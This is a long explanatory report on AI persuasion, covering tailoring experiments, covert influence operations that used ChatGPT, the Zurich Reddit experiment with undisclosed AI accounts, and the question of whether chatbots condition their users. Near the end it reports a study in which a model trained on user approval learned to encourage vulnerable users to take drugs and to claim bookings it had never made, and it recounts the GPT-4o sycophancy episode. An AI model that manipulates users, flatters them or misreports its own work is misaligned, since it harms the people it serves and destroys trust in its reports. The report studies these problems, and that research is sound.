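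Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments on these issues may be the same for everyone. Alternatively, GPT-4 may be unable to predict what particular groups believe, or it may predict only the average view and write to a stereotype. Matz and colleagues noticed a related problem. When they gave ChatGPT several personality traits at once, it wrote a separate sentence for each trait instead of a message suited to someone with that combination.

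Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for tailored AI messages over a single generic one. The LSE Impact Blog (2025) describes a similar result for individually targeted messages about climate policy. Tailoring should have had a good chance to help there, because groups disagree about so many of the details.

### Tailoring in conversation

The strongest evidence for tailoring by AI comes from short online debates. Salvi and colleagues matched 900 Americans with either GPT-4 or another participant and gave each a side to argue, regardless of what they believed. Some opponents received the gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation of the person they were debating.

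When GPT-4 had those facts, its odds of moving people towards its side were 81% higher than those of a human without them. This means that, leaving out ties, it was the more persuasive of the two 64% of the time. Without the facts, its odds were 22% higher, a difference that could have been due to chance. Humans did no better when they had the facts, although they had only a few minutes to read and use them.

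The 81% figure, however, combines the advantages of using GPT-4 and of tailoring. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives the effect of the facts alone, about 49% higher odds. This difference was only just significant (P = 0.04), and each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates. When a small study finds a barely significant effect, the true effect is often smaller. The debates were also unusual because most of them left people more convinced of the side they had been told to argue. Only the debates with the informed GPT-4 did not have this effect.

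Hackenburg and colleagues tested tailoring in much larger experiments with 19 models and found an average gain of 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). They tried three methods. The simplest was to give the model the person's opinion and their explanation of it. Another was to train models on conversations that included these and nine further facts, such as ideology and trust in AI. The third was to give the same information to the model that chose among the chatbot's draft replies. None of these raised the effect by more than a point.

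Tailoring therefore had a real but small effect in these conversations, less than a twentieth of the 9.4 points that an average conversation produced. Each extra claim was associated with 0.3 points, so knowing all this about a person added about as much as making one or two more claims.

### Why the results conflict

Teeny and Matz objected to Hackenburg and Margetts's conclusions, arguing that simple demographic facts were bound to be less useful than a psychological profile. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered that party, race and age strongly shape political opinions, and that campaigns can get data on all three. They added that they had measured changes of opinion, which some of the studies cited against them had not. They agreed that a different method might find a benefit from tailoring.

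The later study by Hackenburg and colleagues makes the dispute about demographics less important, because its models also had information about what people thought and why. That information should be more useful than age or extraversion, yet it added little persuasive power. Personality may matter more when selling holidays and phones than when arguing for policies, since an advertiser can truthfully offer extraverts and introverts different weekends. A tax has the same effects whoever reads about it, though people may care about different effects.

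An ordinary conversation also includes some tailoring. When someone says they oppose a policy because of its cost, any competent chatbot will talk about cost. Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots that had information about people in advance with chatbots that didn't but could still respond to what people said, so they measured only the value of the advance information. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, counts the 2024 experiments on conspiracy theories as evidence for personalisation, because GPT-4 answered each person's own version of a theory. This may well have helped, but the control group discussed an unrelated subject, so the experiments can't show how much better it worked than a good general rebuttal.

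A long list of claims may work because one of them is likely to suit the listener. If so, a chatbot with room for 30 claims has less need of personal facts. In the debates, GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences per stage, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that the personal facts helped it choose which issues to raise. Tailoring may therefore be most useful when the persuader has to be brief, as with the hidden arguments about basic income. The 200-word messages are evidence against this idea, since they were fairly short and tailoring didn't improve them. Nobody has tested the idea directly.

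Better models might also tailor messages better. The experiments with positive results for advertisements used GPT-3 and early versions of ChatGPT, so an effect is possible even with a weak model. The newest models in the large study, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, are far behind those of late 2026. But the better models in that study did not gain noticeably more from personal information, which may be because their general arguments were already good enough to make it less useful.

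Personal data can also help a persuader choose whom to contact, which none of these experiments on wording measured. Working America's canvassing succeeded by selecting people in this way. According to *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, an average effect near zero can hide an effect on the people a campaign singled out. Someone who wanted to discourage one group from voting could use the same argument on all its members.

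### Does tailoring need to be secret?

Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to hide that it knew anything about the reader, partly because voters dislike microtargeting. However, tailoring may work nearly as well when people know about it. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities, and the participants' preference for matching ads did not detectably change. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, reached a similar conclusion with pop-up warnings on political ads. But Simchon and colleagues cite evidence that ads can be much less effective once people learn that a company used information about them without their consent. People may object more to how a company got the information than to the tailoring itself.

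### What a chatbot's memory could change

In all these experiments, the model had a few facts about each person and one chance to use them. Chatbots can now keep information between conversations, so after a year a chatbot might have stored details of someone's debts, illnesses and quarrels.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships. The first group's chatbot had no information about them, the second group's had summaries of the previous days' conversations, and the third group's had a profile based on a long questionnaire. Participants clearly noticed the personalisation. All three groups found their chatbot more useful and competent as the days passed, but personalisation did not speed this up.

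After the first session, people with personalised chatbots were less willing to take the chatbots' advice, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the questionnaire group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot which seems to know you too soon may be off-putting. This can't explain the memory group's result, because its chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The personalised chatbots also had different instructions, which the researchers acknowledge may have caused the difference. The questionnaire group had largely caught up by the fifth day.

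There were some signs that the chatbot's memory matters. People in every group revealed more personal information each day, but the number of disclosures rose faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, although people didn't report telling it more. In a final task about unusual uses for a household object, the memory group accepted slightly more of the AI's plausible suggestions than the group without personalisation, but no more of its impossible ones. The researchers had not planned the analyses of disclosures and plausible suggestions or corrected them for the number of comparisons, so either result could easily be due to chance.

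This study gives little support to the idea that a chatbot gains power over people just by remembering them. But it measured attitudes to advice over only five days, and none of the chatbots was trying to change anyone's opinion. A persuader with a long memory could keep track of which arguments had worked on a person and which had annoyed them, which these chatbots did not do. David Rand, who worked on the study with Tappin, points out in MIT News that online shops can improve their targeting because they see who buys, whereas political campaigns rarely find out whose mind they changed. A chatbot might learn this from what the person says the following week.

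An AI could also time its messages to a person's emotional state. Simchon and colleagues mention a 2017 report that Facebook could identify when teenagers felt "worthless" and "insecure", although the company apparently never offered this capability to advertisers. A chatbot that someone confides in would need little or no special technology to detect such feelings.

To test whether memory adds persuasive power, researchers could recruit people who have used the same chatbot for months and who agree to let it draw on their history. They would randomly assign people to hear the chatbot argue for a position using that history, using only a short statement of their views, or with no prior information about them. A fourth group would hear arguments prepared for somebody else, to separate the effect of fitting the arguments to the person from the effect of preparing them more carefully. The researchers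 would also vary how many months of history the chatbot could use, let it make several attempts, and measure opinions and real choices some weeks later.

If remembering a person's past conversations makes an AI more persuasive, the gain from tailoring should grow with the length of that history and with repeated attempts. If a year of conversations helps no more than a short statement of someone's views, the half-point gain is probably close to the limit for political opinions. Measuring a gain that small would take tens of thousands of people, but a much smaller study should be enough to detect one large enough to justify the fears about Cambridge Analytica.

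## Covert influence operations and undisclosed AI accounts

The people behind an influence operation hide who they are, so their audience can't take their aims into account. Cambridge Analytica's client, by contrast, was known. The Soviet AIDS rumour and Russia's 2016 Twitter accounts were both covert operations of this kind, run without AI.

Much of the evidence about how AI has changed influence operations comes from OpenAI, which can see what operators ask ChatGPT to do and publishes reports about those it bans. The reports show in unusual detail how operators spend their time. But OpenAI sees only its own users, and it has a commercial interest in some of the subjects those users write about.

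### What operators use ChatGPT for

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns that probably originated in China. In one, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", the operators posed as Americans on X and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They seem to have worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They used ChatGPT to write short comments, draw comic strips and caption pictures, and posted the results beside links to real news stories. They also used it for routine office work, such as formatting lists of links, writing code to automate logins and polishing reports.

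The other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", criticised American trade policy in short comments and cartoons. The operators asked for cartoons that showed Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping. One operator called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. According to Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026), these efforts date from late 2025 and early 2026.

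A Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August was more elaborate but relied less on AI. It promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel, whose "sovereignty index" flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that the operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts advertising the institute's articles, and did not use it to write the articles. Investigators checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copies of other people's work, sometimes under the wrong name. One paper on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Another article mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition", apparently because translation software had left the Slavic word for "traffic light" untranslated.

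In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more campaigns. Russians ran one, which OpenAI called "Dark Clark", to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they also used it for fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings.

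The operation's most ambitious project was a research centre that claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. The operators ran it under the name of a made-up woman, Mia Clark, and relied on researchers they hired in the region, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) says OpenAI found more than 60 of the centre's articles, many of them original research.

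AI was more useful to the Iranian campaign, "Bogus Bylines". Its operators invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to improve long English-language articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and to draft emails offering the articles to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation "would have struggled a lot more" to do this a few years ago.

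These cases suggest that AI is most useful to operators when their main obstacle is language. The Burke Institute's operators could fill a website for free by copying text, so they had little need for AI to write it. The research centre made itself look real by hiring real researchers. The Iranian operators had a message and editors to send it to, but they needed English that would pass as a professional's.

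### How far the operations reached

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published at the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI as an investigator. The scale has six categories, and an operation moves up them as its messages spread beyond the accounts and communities where they began.

| Category | What it takes | Example from OpenAI's 2026 reports |
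|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no spread beyond the community where it began | "Tech and Tariffs" |
| 2 | Several platforms without such spread, or one platform with it | Social media comments by "Bogus Bylines" |
| 3 | Several platforms and some spread to real audiences | International Burke Institute, at the lower end |
| 4 | News media outside social networks carry the message | Articles by "Bogus Bylines" |
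| 5 | A celebrity, politician or similar figure takes it up | "Dark Clark" |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or a call for violence | None |

In OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), none of the five operations scored above 2. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category 5, making it the first Category 5 operation the company had disrupted.

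The score is based on an episode in Peru. In reports to their superiors, the operators said that in May 2026 they had posed as Lima's education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators claimed that some schools obeyed and sent photographs. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, and similar stories appeared in Poland. After one of them, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. NPR attributes the high rating to this public response.

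One politician's remark can therefore lift an operation from Category 4 to Category 5, however few people changed their minds. A far-right Polish politician was probably already inclined to dislike Bandera. The scale is useful for tracing where a story spread, but it doesn't measure belief or behaviour, so a Category 5 operation may not have persuaded more people than a Category 3 one.

The operation also drew an official denial in Bolivia. During protests there in May, it released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The denial shows that somebody in government thought the rumour worth answering, but not how many people believed it, and some will have heard the rumour first from the denial. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, also describes false stories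 in Ecuador, including a recording of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians.

The operators' own account of their success is much less reliable. OpenAI found that they took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and warned that their claims "cannot be taken at face value". The operators also claimed credit for a false story about Argentina's president, Javier Milei, buying Cartier collars for his dogs. Investigators had already linked that story to Politology, a successor to the network of the late Russian oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. Lautman reports that OpenAI could not tell whether the operators were boasting about other people's work or belonged to the same organisation.

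Confirmed publication is weak evidence of influence. One outlet that carried the Iranian articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, but Johnson notes that the stories often drew few comments or reactions. Articles also appeared in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can post without an editor's approval. The British site Middle East Monitor is a better example of a real outlet being fooled, because it published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists.

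*Bot Mutiny* reports OpenAI's observation that, among the 30 influence operations the company has exposed, those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. That is plausible, but it is partly true by definition if reach is measured with the Breakout Scale, because an operation earns a 4 by appearing in the news. Operators also didn't need the latest models to get material into real media. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) had already described a Chinese operator who placed long anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American newspapers.

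The Chinese campaigns of June 2026 reached almost nobody. Most of the posts OpenAI identified from "Tech and Tariffs" got little or no visible response, and OpenAI found no sign that "Data Center Bandwagon" had shifted public opinion. The second finding is more credible because OpenAI depends on data centres and would benefit if people thought foreigners were behind the opposition to them.

### Whether AI-written propaganda persuades its readers

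Reach matters only if the message affects the people it reaches. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested whether propaganda written by GPT-3, already an old model by then, could persuade people. They took six articles from covert campaigns that researchers or journalists had traced to Russia or Iran. One claimed that Saudi Arabia would help pay for a wall on the Mexican border. They had GPT-3 write new articles making the same claims, and showed some of their 8,221 American participants either the original or the GPT-3 version.

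Without reading an article, 24.4% of people agreed with its main claim. After reading the original propaganda, 47.4% did, and after reading GPT-3's version, 43.5%. Since everyone in the treated groups got an article, the persuasion rates are

(47.4 − 24.4) / (100 − 24.4) ≈ 30% for the original

(43.5 − 24.4) / (100 − 24.4) ≈ 25% for GPT-3

GPT-3's articles could match the original when a person improved the instructions or threw out the worst ones. Newer models would probably match it without that help. The rates are far higher than those for most real campaigns because the participants read the article and answered immediately. Many had probably never heard the claim before, so they had little reason to doubt it.

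*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues, 2025) examined DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia that posed as a Washington news outlet. In September 2023, the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from other sources. It then published more articles, on a wider range of subjects, and participants in a survey experiment found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

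The result supports the idea that AI lets a propagandist produce more without losing quality. It doesn't show that more people read the site or believed it, because the researchers had to recruit their own readers to test the articles. A single false story probably helped the site more than its increased output did. In late 2023 DCWeekly reported that associates of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two yachts with American aid, and some members of Congress repeated the claim. By the logic of the Breakout Scale, the story would also be a 5, almost three years before Dark Clark.

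### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested undisclosed AI accounts on people who had not agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds.

The researchers compared three kinds of AI-written comment. A model wrote the generic ones from the post alone. For the personalised ones, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. For the third kind, they trained a model on comments that had previously won deltas. According to their draft, personalised comments won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and those from the model trained on winning comments 9%, compared with about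 3% for human comments.

The AI had to persuade people who weren't being paid to listen, which is impressive at face value, but these people had asked strangers to argue with them, much as the shoppers in the book experiment had asked for a recommendation. The researchers also didn't randomly assign posts to a human or an AI. The human figure includes whatever passing users felt like writing, so it doesn't show how the AI compares with people who were trying hard. A delta records only what somebody said in public at the time. The comparison between the AI comments is sounder, and it agrees with the larger experiments on tailoring in finding that guessing personal details made almost no difference.

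The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and many users were furious. Nobody had consented, and the forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. The AI had posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers had falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent. They said in their defence that the subject was important, that telling people would have spoiled the test, and that they had read each comment before posting it. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team agreed not to publish.

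The false identities are a scientific problem as well as an ethical one, because an argument may be more persuasive when it seems to come from someone with painful experience of the subject. The results could therefore reflect good arguments, lies about who wrote them, or both.

Reddit later let the moderators release an archive of the comments. A 2026 content analysis found that more than two thirds of them adopted an identity or appealed to the reader's identity, and that nearly all claimed some kind of authority. Compared with human counter-arguments on the forum, they were more adversarial and relied more on outside sources than on personal experience. So the invented survivors and counsellors were not typical of the AI's arguments. Content analysis can't show which features of the comments persuaded people.

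### Are there AI swarms yet?

Some parts of the AI-run swarms that Schroeder and colleagues forecast already exist. In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer found 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to write their posts, many of which promoted suspicious cryptocurrency sites. Trend Micro describes a man who wrote scripts that had Google's Gemini write posts as a patriotic American veteran. The people behind "Data Center Bandwagon" planned accounts that would have believable daily lives, reply to each other and test different subjects on different audiences, but they were still asking ChatGPT for comments and tidying up links by hand.

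In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described nearly 400 pages of leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. According to the documents, GoLaxy had a system that monitored social media, built profiles of individuals and generated messages tailored to them, and the company had collected information on at least 117 members of the US Congress and worked on campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy disputed this account. The documents are good evidence of what the company wanted to build and sell, but they contain no independent measurement of whether it changed anyone's mind.

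No operation publicly known by late 2026 clearly has all the features of a swarm. The forecast depends on accounts creating a false impression of agreement, which requires their target audience to see them, and existing attempts have had trouble achieving this. In "Tech and Tariffs", a group of linked accounts had few or no followers and only a few posts each, and X suspended them. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* similarly finds that some AI-enabled operations mass-produce low-quality material and get minimal engagement.

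This is only weak evidence against the forecast, since Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to succeed by being patient and convincing, and nobody has shown that these operators tried that for long. An account that spent two years discussing football before it mentioned politics would look very different from the ones X removed. It would also take more time, if not more computing, to build, and a platform could undo all that work in an afternoon by removing the account.

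### Planting material for chatbots to find

An operator who can't attract readers might try to influence chatbots' answers instead. A chatbot with web search reads far more than any person, and people often trust it more than an unfamiliar website. The Pravda network, a group of sites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages, seems poorly designed for human readers. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested that the network might be aimed mainly at AI systems, and called the practice "LLM grooming".

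NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, then tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower rate later that year. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, they put questions about Kremlin claims to four chatbots, and 5% of the answers repeated disinformation. About 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to debunk them.

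The two tests used different questions, which probably explains much of the difference in their results. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited the network mainly on obscure claims that reliable outlets had not covered. In such a "data void", a search may return little except propaganda, whether or not anyone planned to fool a chatbot. A propagandist can still exploit this by inventing a claim so specific that nobody has refuted it. But a user has to ask about the claim before the chatbot can repeat it, so they must first hear of it elsewhere.

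All these chatbots are now well out of date, and companies can change which sources their products rely on. Neither test measured how many real users asked such questions or believed the answers. To find out, researchers would need to sample ordinary conversations in which a chatbot cited a planted source and compare those users' later beliefs with those of similar users whose answers didn't cite one.

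### Campaigns that text voters

In the 2026 American midterm elections, some campaigns used AI to text with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) explains that a campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions on how to engage people. The model can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used the technology even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI". He wanted voters to feel that somebody was listening to them.

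A campaign that texts in its own name conceals much less than Dark Clark did, though it may conceal whether a volunteer or a machine is replying. Like everyone else, it also has trouble getting people's attention. At the 1.7% reply rate that Tadepalli reported for one such campaign, starting 1,000 conversations takes about 59,000 texts. AI can answer everyone who replies, which volunteers might not manage, but it doesn't make the other 58,000 people reply. Voters may also become less willing to answer any campaign once many campaigns can text them without staff.

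### Cheap writing and scarce readers

Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI had helped operators to write more and translate better, but that without a credible way to put the material in front of people they would "struggle getting it across". Most of the evidence that has emerged since supports him. If writing takes up a tenth of an operation's budget, getting it for free lets the operators do only about 11% more with the same money. The saving is larger for an operation that spends most of its money on writers, but such an operation may be producing text that nobody reads.

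Bogus Bylines is the best argument on the other side. Better English saved its operators time and also got their work past editors, who then supplied the readers. Making good writing easier to produce can therefore also help it reach readers wherever a human gatekeeper judges strangers mainly by the quality of their writing. That advantage should shrink, because editors will presumably start to check who the author is as more of them receive well-written articles from people who don't exist.

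AI seems to have made covert operations cheaper and somewhat more competent, but not yet clearly more persuasive in practice. Antoniuk reports OpenAI as saying that the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier.

### Operations that nobody has found

This record may be missing the best operations. Linvill told NPR that using ChatGPT as a shortcut "helped get them caught", and more careful operators would avoid it. Yang and Menczer found the accounts they studied because some had posted ChatGPT's refusals by mistake. Anyone can run a freely available model on their own computers, where no AI company can see the requests. According to OpenAI's June report, one Chinese strategy for covert operations emphasises running models this way.

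Operators also move between AI companies' services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that an operation Anthropic had exposed was run by an actor OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier.

However, success can also expose an operation. A story that spreads widely attracts fact-checkers, journalists and rival governments, while a fake account with no followers may go unnoticed for years. The public record may therefore omit many ineffective operations as well as some effective ones. An operation could change many minds without being traced, but it would have to reach a large audience and look ordinary to everyone in it.

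Overlaps between investigators could help to estimate how many operations go undetected. Biologists use this method to count fish: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one investigator finds n₁ operations, another finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

Suppose an AI company finds 30 operations, a social network finds 40, and 10 are the same. The estimated total is 30 × 40 ÷ 10 = 120. Together they have found 60, so an estimated 60 are still hidden. This method assumes that each investigator's chance of finding an operation doesn't depend on whether the other found it. In practice both probably catch the clumsy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Sharing tips would increase the overlap further, so investigators would have to record what each had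 found before sharing them.

A platform could also thoroughly check a random sample of all its accounts and publish how many turned out to be fake. Or it could let an independent team run harmless test accounts and see what share the platform's detection systems caught. Neither would show whether the hidden operations work. For that, platforms would have to record who saw posts from accounts they later identified as fake, and let researchers link those records to surveys of consenting users. Gregory Eady and colleagues did something like this for the Russian accounts of 2016, but they could only estimate the exposure that platforms could measure.

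## Whether AI systems condition their users

An influence operation has to find readers and convince them, but a chatbot might change what people do without convincing them of anything, if using it is rewarding enough to build a habit. Critics often say that AI trains or conditions its users in this way. This claim conflates two kinds of learning, and the evidence for one is far better than for the other.

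AI systems learn from people. If a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings, and users rate flattery even slightly higher than candour, the chatbot will flatter them more, even if nobody wants it to.

An AI system may also train its users by rewarding them. Someone who feels better after telling a chatbot about a quarrel may open it after the next quarrel, and eventually do so without much thought. A company could produce this habit without planning to, even if it only wanted satisfied customers. Engineers can measure how training changes a model, but it is harder to tell whether a user who keeps coming back has formed a habit or just finds the chatbot useful.

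### Steering choices with one-cent rewards

A machine can shape people's choices through rewards alone, at least in a very simple game. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) had people choose repeatedly between two squares on a screen, then showed them a smiling face if they had earned a cent or a sad face if they hadn't. Before each choice, a program set which squares would pay. It was designed to make people prefer one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each over the whole game.

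The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate human players, using the choices of 484 people who had played without an opponent. They then trained the program, which they called an adversary, by having it play against the imitation. This took far more games than real people could have played. Finally, they tested the adversary on 157 people, who chose the target square 70% of the time.

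The adversary achieved this mostly through timing. It began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once a player had settled on that square, it placed rewards on the other one, where the player was unlikely to find them, and so used up its quota. Meanwhile it rewarded the target only occasionally, which was enough to keep players choosing it. If a player strayed, it rewarded the target more often for a while.

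Dan and Loewenstein introduced the game in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), where they announced a competition to find out whether mathematical models of choice or psychological rules of thumb are better for influencing people. With Ori Plonsky, they later tested the entries on 3,521 people.

The most successful entry relied on the rule of thumb that people like patterns. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes how the algorithm rewarded choices of the target at regular, slowly lengthening intervals and broke off the pattern whenever a player tried the other side. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time. The best schedule that ignored players' choices did about five percentage points worse, so reacting to each player helped a little, as tailoring arguments to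 individuals does.

Steering cost some players money. With 25 rewards on each side, someone who chose the target with probability p, regardless of the schedule, would expect to find

25p + 25(1 − p) = 25

Players who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 on average, and the rest found 24.6, so the steered players did about as well as if they had tossed a coin.

These experiments show covert influence without any argument, but they may not show an automatic habit. Players wanted the money, and preferring the target was reasonable because, as far as they could tell, it paid better. The program had hidden the other side's rewards. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that adjusts its estimate of each action's value by a fraction of the gap between expected and actual reward, much as in the Rescorla–Wagner equation. When they used that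 adversary on their model of human players, the model chose the target only 58% of the time, so people evidently do something more complicated than add up past rewards.

Two other tasks had more modest or more familiar results. In one, people had to press a key for a common shape and hold back for a rare one. The adversary raised the average number of mistakes in 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7 by changing only when the rare shapes appeared. In the other, a person could send the adversary some of their money in each of ten rounds. The amount tripled, and the adversary chose how much to return. A version trained to keep as much as possible repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned more than a program that repaid at random. Another version, trained to make both players' earnings equal, also began generously and narrowed the gap.

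The adversary found the first strategy by trial and error against a model of human behaviour, though a swindler could have thought of it. A company with records of millions of conversations could build a much more detailed model. But it would face much harder conditions than the researchers did, because its users have other things to do, other sources of reward, and more options than a choice between two squares.

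### What a model learns from a thumbs-up

Dezfouli and colleagues gave their program a target. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the only aim is approval. Micah Carroll had earlier argued that systems trained on people's reactions have an incentive to change people. The researchers took Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, and trained it further to get a thumbs-up from users, who were played by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations and adjusted the model towards replies that had earned a thumbs-up and away from those that had earned a thumbs-down.

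The model began to behave badly within a few rounds. It encouraged simulated users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreed with even the most extreme political views. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks. The researchers also had it act as a booking assistant with a faulty booking tool. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that it had made the booking.

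Most people would not thank a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues repeated the drug-and-theft conversations with a group of users in which only 2% would. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else proper advice.

A simplified calculation shows why. A thumbs-up counts as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1. Two users in 100 approve only of encouragement, and the other 98 approve only of sensible advice. A model that always gives sensible advice scores (98 − 2) / 100 = 0.96 on average, and one that always encourages people scores −0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it approves of scores 1. The extra 0.04 comes entirely from encouraging the people most easily harmed, and training for approval pushes the model towards doing so.

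Adding standard safety examples did little to stop the manipulation, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model discard harmful conversations before training often helped. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage people from making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The manipulative models' scores on common tests for sycophancy and toxic language often did not change.

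The users in the study were simulated, and the researchers concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The study shows what training on approval can produce if a few people approve of the wrong things, but not how many people do. Williams and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues from the same year as evidence that the problem isn't confined to simulations. There, training on ratings taught models to mislead the real people evaluating their answers.

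A milder version of the problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used in training. It believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

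Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and the company released it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted this behaviour, so the episode is good evidence that a company can accidentally train a chatbot to flatter people. It is weaker evidence that the ratings were the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The company noticed within days, partly because the flattery was so widespread. A model that misled only 2% of its users could go unnoticed for much longer.

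### What flattery does to users

AI models were sycophantic both before and after that update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong. On average, the models' answers contradicted that verdict in 51% of cases.

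The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. On a seven-point scale, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

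Much of this is ordinary persuasion, since a chatbot that tells someone they did nothing wrong is making a claim. The willingness to come back would be expected if agreement acted as a reward. However, Cheng and colleagues asked people about their intentions after a single conversation and did not measure whether they returned.

Praise isn't rewarding for everyone either. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed what ChatGPT users wrote about sycophancy and found that many were irritated by flattering opening lines. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction. Some people described becoming dependent on ChatGPT's approval, and users thought that isolated people and those with mental health problems were most at risk.

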